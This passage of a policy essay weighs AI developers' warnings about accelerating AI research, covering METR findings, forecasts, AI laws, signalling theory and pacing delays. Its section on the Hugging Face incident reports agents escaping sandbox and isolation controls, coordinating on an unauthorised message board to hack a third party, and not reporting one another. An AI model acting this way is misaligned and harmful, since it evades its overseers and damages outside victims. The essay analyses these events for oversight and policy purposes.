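If experiment compute stays fixed, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate for tripling to about ten times, because researchers make the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Ten times the labour would be equivalent to every researcher doing ten days' work each day.

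Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure. The match is only modest support, because people can easily overrate a tool that makes work feel faster, and because the formula is a deliberate simplification that assumes extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If every promising idea needs a week on a large cluster, researchers who think ten times faster will mostly have more ideas waiting to be tested.

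### The companies' own counts

Anthropic, one of the companies giving the warnings, estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate has been widely repeated, including in the headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The method matters as much as the number, because Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work.

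Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure its share of the progress. If Claude runs fifty routine experiments to test a person's idea, it will have done most of the tasks, even though the idea made them worth doing. The rise since February is more informative than the level, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way. The company plans to have embedded evaluators monitor such figures, which would make them more credible.

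OpenAI reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the figure only counts how long agents run, in units of eight hours. It doesn't show that AI has tripled or quadrupled the company's research, because three agents that each run for eight hours and produce nothing still add three workdays.

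OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warned that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress below what the company's usage figures suggested. It also announced that OpenAI had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

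OpenAI's November data give a better idea of what such an intern can do alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. The agents are therefore useful but unreliable, and someone has to check their work.

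AI systems may be improving at the judgment that people still supply. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This was also a company's internal experiment. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University concluded in *When AI Builds AI* that public evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

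### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, changed its predictions five days after METR published. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research during 2027. By the summer of 2026, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expects the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The group roughly defines that milestone as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and no people than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

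In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect the milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They calculate from METR's estimates that if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Even on its most aggressive settings, their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

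They then projected the trend forward in several ways. A straight-line projection of AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to investigate) gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on automation gave late 2027, and employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

These dates are less independent than they look, because most of the methods draw on data from Anthropic. The group said METR's report was the biggest single influence on its forecast. It published the forecast quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and could not establish why its earlier model had been wrong. A model that has just missed a large acceleration could also miss a slowdown.

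Other forecasters moved in the same direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes one of the most alarming predictions, from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Much of this revision followed METR's assessment, so the new forecasts are not each a separate piece of evidence.

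### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's oversight of its AI agents proved weak during a test in 2026. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, the company was running thousands of agents on secured computers without internet access and intended to keep them separate from one another. Many of them got around both restrictions and coordinated a several-day hack of Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models.

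Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents organised it on a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents took part. Together, the agents could pursue goals that none could have achieved alone, and a safety test that examines one agent at a time would miss that danger.

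The investigators had data on about 1,200 agents with some involvement. In at least twenty transcripts, an agent's reasoning covered whether it should take part in the attack or in other cheating. Three agents considered warning a person, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried to. OpenAI therefore could not count on other agents to report one that misbehaved.

The transcripts also show why Pachocki's warning about monitoring matters. Investigators could count the agents' doubts because the agents had written them down. If written reasoning becomes less revealing, as he expects, the next investigators will have less evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted in September that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely while keeping its models' aims in line with people's.

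Giving outside investigators access considerably changed what the public learned. OpenAI published its own technical report on the attack and promised better training, supervision and incident response. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed those steps but said the company had left the most important questions mostly unanswered. He found the outside investigators' account far more alarming, though they had only six days on site and their inquiry was far from exhaustive.

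The attack is strong evidence that a developer's controls can fail, but weaker evidence that legislators are too slow, because OpenAI chose how many agents to run and how to monitor them. Commercial pressure to move fast can also weaken supervision inside a company. The Next Web reported that human review of code became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of it. The company could remove that bottleneck by letting AI approve more code, but people would then understand less of what they were running.

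### What the law requires, and from when

Three large states have passed laws governing frontier AI developers, while Congress is still considering bills. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the state requirements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the federal proposals as they stood on 4 December.

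| Measure | Status | Start | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits of large developers |
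| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Federal proposal | Not law | Federal evaluations and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Federal proposal | Not law | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Most measures 18 months after becoming law | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, possible limits on the speed of progress |

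The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would also set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

California's law took effect about two years and seven months after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and it is much weaker than what he requested. The state laws mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing, and don't limit how fast they train models. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, but the law's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue.

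Disclosure could still fix part of the problem METR found. Internal models can accelerate research long before customers see them, and SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the companies write those assessments themselves. Illinois's independent audits won't start until about a year and a half after the governor signed the law, and the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before then.

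The SAFE AI Act addresses the warnings most directly. Its government evaluators could read the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's public report, and its liability rule would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It could also give the government power over how fast capabilities grow, similar to the pacing Amodei requested. But it is still a discussion draft, which backers circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill.

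### Eighteen months on Epoch's index

Epoch's index gives a rough sense of how far AI might advance while the SAFE AI Act was starting up. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Over 18 months, that comes to

14 points a year × 1.5 years = 21 points.

When Epoch introduced the index in 2025, it set the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. The start-up period therefore covers slightly more than the gap between those models, which came out in June 2024 and August 2025. If Congress had passed a law with the same delay on the day OpenAI released GPT-5, most of it would not take effect until February 2027. Epoch reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had already reached 174, which is 24 points above GPT-5.

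If the SAFE AI Act became law now and the trend continued, the best model would score about 195 on the index when the new regulator began most of its work. That model would be about as far above Claude Fable 5.2 as GPT-5 was above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At Anthropic's recent internal pace of 29 points a year, the rise would be about 44 points, though that pace is measured on AECI, a variant of the index whose points may not be exactly equivalent.

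The index has no natural unit, so a 21-point gain at the top of the scale may not mean the same practical improvement as the same gain lower down. Models with similar scores can also differ greatly at work. Epoch found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index. But when Epoch's staff graded the models on tasks from their own work, Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points behind Fable.

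A law also stays in force as models improve, so a duty to admit evaluators applies just as well to a model that scores 195 as to one that scores 174. The main problems with the delay are that developers could do harm before the duty begins and that officials would have to learn about new systems while setting up an agency. State laws would still apply in the meantime, and a regulator could use the time to hire staff and build its tests. The calculation therefore supports starting early more than it supports the view that regulation is futile.

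### Reasons to expect more time

Some researchers still expect the transition to take much longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. If he is right, Congress has time to set up an agency, learn from its mistakes and amend the law. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That chance is high enough to justify preparing. With an 18-month start-up period, a law would have to pass by mid-2027 to be working by then.

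Much of the disagreement over dates is about how much bottlenecks will slow progress. AI can write code and suggest experiments more cheaply than people, but it still needs chips to run the experiments, and some results take weeks. OpenAI's agents are still poor at some complex engineering, and people at OpenAI still decide which research to pursue. As AI speeds up the easy parts of a project, the slow parts take up a growing share of the time. If AI made 80% of a project instantaneous and left the other 20% unchanged, the project would be only five times faster.

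METR looked for bottlenecks of this kind and found none that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of METR's most important conclusions, but also one of the hardest for outsiders to test, because Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. CSET was more cautious and warned that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. Policymakers may therefore have to act before the evidence is clear.

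Governments can also act before new laws pass, because they already have legal powers over AI companies. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as Lawfare recounted. Courts can hear claims that a developer's negligence harmed someone, and prosecutors can use computer crime laws against people who direct an attack. Rules about human intent are harder to apply to an attack that AI agents begin on their own, which is a reason to clarify liability, but the developer is still subject to the law.

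Emergency powers work best when officials know what to stop, and they cannot replace people who understand a training run or can tell whether a safeguard works. Legislators could get more of the information they need without waiting for any of the three bills. Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggested that Congress ask for METR's unredacted report. Congress already has the power to demand such evidence, so the speed of AI development doesn't fully explain why it doesn't know what Anthropic showed METR.

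## What a warning can reveal about the speaker's beliefs

METR's findings help show whether the warnings are accurate, but a warning's accuracy doesn't establish whether the speaker believes it. Outsiders rarely see direct evidence of a chief executive's beliefs, such as a frank message to a colleague, so they must infer them from public words and actions. Economists and scholars of international relations have studied this kind of inference since the 1970s.

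### When words are enough

Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability and an employer who doesn't. The employer has a demanding job that suits an able person and an easier one that suits a less able person. If the applicant would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can just ask her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will always claim to be able, and the employer will learn nothing from her answer.

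Suppose an AI developer's warning would lead only to a strict licensing law that cost every developer money. A company that saw no danger would keep quiet, so a warning would be good evidence of concern. But if the warning also persuades investors that the company's product is extraordinarily powerful, a company that sees no danger may want to give it too.

Most speakers share some of their listeners' interests but not all of them. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such a speaker can still convey something, but only in vague terms. Suppose the risk from a technology lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The government wants its response to match the risk, while the company, which knows the risk, wants a response 0.1 stronger. If the government believed exact figures, the company would add 0.1 to the true figure. The government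 would learn to subtract 0.1, and the company would then add more.

A choice between two words can still convey information. Suppose the company reports "low" risk below 0.3 and "high" risk above it, and the government responds at the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A company that knows the risk is 0.2 would like a response of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports "low". The company can convey less as the gap between what the two sides want widens. In this example, even a choice between two words conveys nothing once the gap reaches 0.25.

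This is a reason to take the general direction of a warning more seriously than its exact dates and percentages. But the calculation assumes the government knows which way the company is biased, and this is unclear for AI developers. A company raising money may want to exaggerate what its models can do, while one that fears regulation may want to play it down. Anthropic's risk report in August was understated.

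A listener could also ignore everything a company says. If nobody listens, the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful, so nobody has a reason to listen. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin thought it was unrealistic. Listeners usually start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Farrell and Rabin also noted that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts.

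### When a sacrifice is informative

A costly act is evidence of sincerity only if it costs insincere people more than sincere ones. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) demonstrated this with a model of an employer who cannot tell which applicants are more productive. Some would produce 1 unit of value and others 2. Education doesn't make anyone better at the job, but each unit of it costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5.

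Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The more productive applicants study because they end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. The less productive would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they don't study. The employer can therefore identify the productive applicants by their education, even though the education is useless.

If education were equally difficult and expensive for more and less productive workers, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Spence also described a market in which everyone studies because anyone who didn't would look unproductive. The employer again learns nothing, even though everyone has spent time and money on education. Published AI safety frameworks may be similarly uninformative. Writing one takes effort, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish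 one whether or not they are worried.

A delay has a lower net cost for a concerned company because the company also values preventing the harm that the delay might avert. Suppose two companies would each lose $500 million in revenue by holding back a model for six months, and would each gain $200 million from a better reputation. The concerned company thinks the delay would prevent harm that it values at $400 million, so it comes out $100 million ahead by delaying. The unconcerned company would lose $300 million, so it releases its model on time. If the better reputation were worth $600 million, both would delay, and observers could not tell from the delay which company was concerned.

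### Promises and spending

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for a national leader to send a costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands with a public threat or promise, so that their own citizens will punish them for backing down, or they can sink costs by doing something that is expensive from the start, such as mobilising troops. An AI developer ties its hands when it promises customers not to release a model without outside approval, and sinks costs when it spends $1 billion on security. The promise changes what the developer will want to do later, while the spending mainly shows what it was willing to give up.

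Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added installment costs, which the sender incurs over time, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs at the start but can partly recover. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters recovers some of the expense through lower losses if it goes to war. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

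Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only for breaking its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does later | Investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, whatever it does later | Continuing verification of AI systems |
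| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover some of the cost | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

"Decoding Intentions" includes a case study of Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. The paper treats the delay as a credible signal because Anthropic gave up possible revenue. By that reasoning, the signal's strength depends on how much revenue Anthropic expected to lose and how much it expected to gain from a reputation for caution.

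Superhuman AI makes such signals harder to trust because the gains from developing it may be enormous. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examined how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They concluded that sunk costs work poorly as a signal, because an aggressive state gains even more from looking peaceful than a peaceful one does. It would accept the losses, wait until it had overwhelming power and then attack.

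Their analysis is about states, but companies face a similar problem. If an unconcerned developer thought winning was worth $5 trillion, spending $1 billion to look responsible would take only 0.02% of the prize. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising. They suggest a state could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. A developer might similarly deposit $10 billion with a third party and lose it if evaluators found that it had trained a model beyond an agreed limit. Even this might not be enough if the prize were large, and such arrangements have little precedent.

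### How far to change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, it is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the company is concerned ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be concerned or unconcerned, which is odds of 1 to 1. The observer also thinks that a concerned company would issue a public warning with probability 0.8 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.7. These numbers are illustrative. If the company issues a warning, the odds become

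1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 1.14.

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. Here that is 1.14 ÷ 2.14, or about 53%, so the warning has raised the observer's belief by only three percentage points.

Now suppose the company follows the warning with a costly act, which a concerned company would take with probability 0.5 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.1. The odds become

1.14 × (0.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 5.7,

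which is a probability of about 85%. The costly act does almost all the work, as it would have raised belief to 83% without any warning. Failing to act is evidence too. If the company warns and then does nothing, the likelihood ratio for doing nothing is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, and belief falls to about 39%.

The conclusion also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Someone who initially saw only a 5% chance that the company was concerned would raise that to about 23% after both the warning and the costly act. Two reasonable people can therefore agree about what a company did and still disagree about whether it is sincere.

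Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the observer knows whether the company is concerned. They may not be, because an unconcerned company might plan a warning and a delay as one publicity campaign. If unconcerned companies that issue warnings also delay with probability 0.3 rather than 0.1, the observer's belief that the company is concerned rises to only 66%.

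An executive who publishes ten essays for the same reason provides little more evidence than one essay would. If the ten warnings were independent, they would together raise belief from 50% to 79%.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Nobody has measured the probabilities in the example. The employers in Spence's model eventually discover how productive their workers are, so they can correct their beliefs before the next round of hiring. People who watch AI companies can seldom check whether an executive was sincere. They have no set of companies with known beliefs from which to estimate whether an unconcerned company would delay a model with probability 0.1 or 0.4.

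Dividing companies into concerned and unconcerned also doesn't show which are self-interested, since either kind can be. Lawfare described Amodei as thoughtful about AI's benefits and dangers but warned that his large financial stake might directly or indirectly affect his analysis. For example, he might sincerely overestimate how much the world needs Anthropic to stay at the frontier. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* compares technologists to Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists through every disaster that all is for the best. Pangloss's optimism is sincere, so evidence that an executive is sincere doesn't answer the article's objection, which is that such optimism leads people to trust those who claim to be responsible.

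People within a company may also disagree. Its chief scientist may be frightened while its head of sales is not, and its release dates may be a compromise between them. An essay is therefore better evidence of its author's beliefs than of the company's. Individual sacrifices are easier to interpret. If an employee resigns over safety and gives up $2 million in shares, that is evidence of the employee's own beliefs. Even a sincere company's intentions can change. Patell and Guest point out that a state's intentions can shift as its officials change or as it gains power, and a company's could shift under a new chief executive or as it becomes much richer.

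A delay can cost a developer less than it appears to. A developer that is short of chips, or whose model is not ready, may describe a delay it needed anyway as restraint. If this raises the probability that an unconcerned company would delay from 10% to 40%, the warning and delay together raise the probability that the company is concerned to only 59%. CSET cautions that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

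Finally, sincerity is a poor guide to whether a warning is true. A locksmith may talk about burglaries to sell locks, but crime figures can still show whether burglaries are rising. METR's evidence that Anthropic's progress has accelerated is just as strong if Amodei's motives are entirely commercial, and his predictions could be wrong even if he believes them all.

### Four tests of a warning

The theory suggests four tests of a warning's sincerity: what the speaker lost by giving it, whether outsiders can verify the basis for it, whether the speaker has been consistent over time, and whether the speaker gains if people believe it.

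How much a sacrifice reveals depends on how much an unconcerned company would have lost by making it, after subtracting any benefits. Medium-sized sacrifices are often the most useful evidence. Spence showed that a signal can fail when it is available only in fixed amounts, because a small amount may be too easy to acquire to distinguish productive people from unproductive ones, and a large amount may be too hard for anyone to acquire. A blog post requires too little sacrifice to reveal much. Closing the company would be very strong evidence of concern, but even a frightened founder might refuse if they expected less careful rivals to carry on, so refusing is weak evidence of insincerity.

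A company can invent a claim more easily than a result that an outsider has checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which speakers can hide evidence but cannot lie. Under those conditions, silence can be revealing. Suppose three developers have certified safety scores of 90, 60 and 30, and publishing is free. The developer with 90 publishes. Observers then expect the silent developers to average 45, so the one with 60 publishes too, and observers can infer that the remaining developer scored 30.

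A company's silence reveals less about its beliefs when it has a good reason for secrecy, as Anthropic may have had for its redactions in METR's report. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026), selectively publishing evidence that makes a warning look more severe can undermine trust in the evidence that laboratories share.

Developers' past promises have been hard to verify. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers gave a zero when they found too little public evidence, so a company with excellent but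 secret security would score the same as one with none. They recommend that companies make precise commitments and later report what they did to meet each one. The think tank CNAS (2025) expects voluntary information-sharing with the US government to become less adequate as transparency becomes more burdensome for the laboratories.

Consistency is more informative about AI developers than about Spence's job applicants. Most applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, whereas a few AI companies address the same legislators and journalists year after year. A speaker who gives senators, investors and employees the same account is more credible than one who changes it to suit each audience. A speaker can change their mind and still be sincere if new evidence explains the change. Amodei, for example, gave reasons for changing his mind about a slowdown, and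 observers can judge those reasons.

A company's actions can also seem to contradict its warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* found their June 2026 warnings awkward to reconcile with their actions. But a company that believes it must stay at the frontier to make AI safer would also release new models. OpenAI gave that reason in its 2018 charter, more than four years before ChatGPT, so it did not invent the argument to defend a successful product. The argument is still convenient for OpenAI because it justifies nearly any release.

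Whether a speaker gains from a warning depends on who is listening. The licensing proposal in Altman's 2023 testimony offered OpenAI little obvious advantage over start-ups, but the testimony could still have impressed OpenAI's customers and investors. A company that would profit from a warning is more likely to give one even if it is unconcerned, so the warning is weak evidence of what the company believes. But the profit alone is not evidence that the company is lying.

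## What the developers did after warning

The argument that the developers' concern is real is strongest for Amodei, who worried about AI before he had an AI company to promote. In *Part 2*, he recalls joining work on AI's risks as early as 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed. He also has personal reasons to want AI to advance quickly. In his September essay, he wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself had survived an early cancer. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so asking for a slowdown means accepting that some cures may come later.

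Many employees of frontier developers share his concern, and *Pacing the Frontier* now has 1,386 signatures. These employees often own shares in their employer and could lose money if a slowdown reduced its value. But signing was easy, at least at Anthropic, because the company itself endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. What the companies gave up later in the year is better evidence of concern than the signatures.

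### Delays at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of examples. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it pursues the aims its developers intend) and the security of its weights, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

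The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and it adopted the 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay could use up nearly half its lead.

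The sacrifice may have been smaller than this suggests. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another commenter replied that a whistleblower would expose a fake pause. That is a good reason to think the delay is real, but employees would have nothing to expose if a real delay also happened to suit Anthropic.

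Investors did not seem to expect a large loss. Parekh, citing Reuters, noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news, after dipping below their $83 offering price the week before. If a company can expect its shares to rise when it announces a delay, a company that isn't worried about the risks might announce one too. But a few hours of trading are weak evidence of the delay's long-term cost, and Anthropic could not have been sure how investors would react.

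The pause on general release probably cost Anthropic more in the short term, since it couldn't sell new models to most customers. But even a company with no fear of superintelligence would have a business reason for such a pause, because victims of cyberattacks carried out with its product might sue. The training delay is therefore better evidence of concern about more powerful AI, although outsiders can't see it as easily as the pause on release.

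OpenAI's pause on its most capable models in September is harder to interpret because it came after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, which would have given any company reason to stop and investigate. Pachocki's pledge to withhold further scaling leaves the decision to OpenAI. The company also delayed its share offering, which it may have done for safety or because it expected the shares to sell for too little.

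OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores was a small sacrifice, since it helped competitors follow the company's progress. But a limit based on those scores might be unreliable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) pointed out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a very capable model could avoid ever using the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so its perplexity would be worse than its abilities would suggest. A developer could use tricks like this to stay within a limit while its models kept improving.

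### How six weeks became two or three days

Anthropic's training delay will probably slow AI progress by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate when dangerous capabilities would arrive with and without the delay. The median difference was two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

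The difference is small because Anthropic postponed one training run and continued its other research. Staff can still test new methods, with help from the models they already have. For six weeks they lack only the extra speed that the next model would have given them. A simplified formula shows how this works. If the next model would make research *s* times as fast as it is with the current one, a delay of 42 days costs

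42 × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

If the next model would make research 6% faster, *s* is 1.06 and the loss is about 2.4 days. If it would double the speed, the loss is 21 days. The loss approaches the full 42 days only if research can barely continue without the new model. The project's own model is much more detailed than this formula. Anthropic can recover some of the lost time by building any improvements it finds during the delay into the postponed model.

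A waiting period has a larger effect if the company applies it to every new model, because slower research at each stage delays the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives.

| Measure | Milestone | Median postponement |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
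| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
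| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

These estimates are uncertain, and they all come from one model, so they are not independent. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, 126 days is only about a third of a year, and Amodei had hoped pacing would provide "an extra year or two".

Häggström (2026) was harsher. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström argued that a sensible driver would stop, but Amodei was offering to slow to 85. He supposed that dangerous AI might be six generations of Claude away. Six 14-day waits would then total only 84 days, and research would continue throughout.

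The estimates measure how much Anthropic's actions slow AI, not how much they hurt Anthropic. A product that comes out six weeks late can lose customers even if the delay pushes superintelligence back by only three days. But if Anthropic loses only a few days of research, it gives up little of its position in the race. The estimates also leave out the benefit Amodei wanted most from the delay, which was time to make the weights harder to steal. Six weeks of that work would be just as useful regardless of how the delay affects the date of superintelligence.

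### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders could judge these delays better if they could see what happened inside the companies. Embedded evaluators are supposed to make that possible. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and question employees directly. If Anthropic said it had kept a new model out of capabilities research for 14 days, for example, an evaluator could check the records of who had used it.

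METR was the first group to receive such access at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six of its staff work in the company's offices with company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require them to redact some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic may therefore be able to hide evidence that readers need to judge those conclusions.

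The first evaluator Anthropic announced was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the evaluations directly, although it said that money from a shared pool or from government would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Neither source of funding exists yet, and there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

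Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it examines and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An extra $200 million a year would be less than 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. But the money could matter a great deal to Faculty's managers, and a company that relies on Claude Code daily has a practical reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

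OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

The four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Goodfire will examine what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought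 this resembled contract work.

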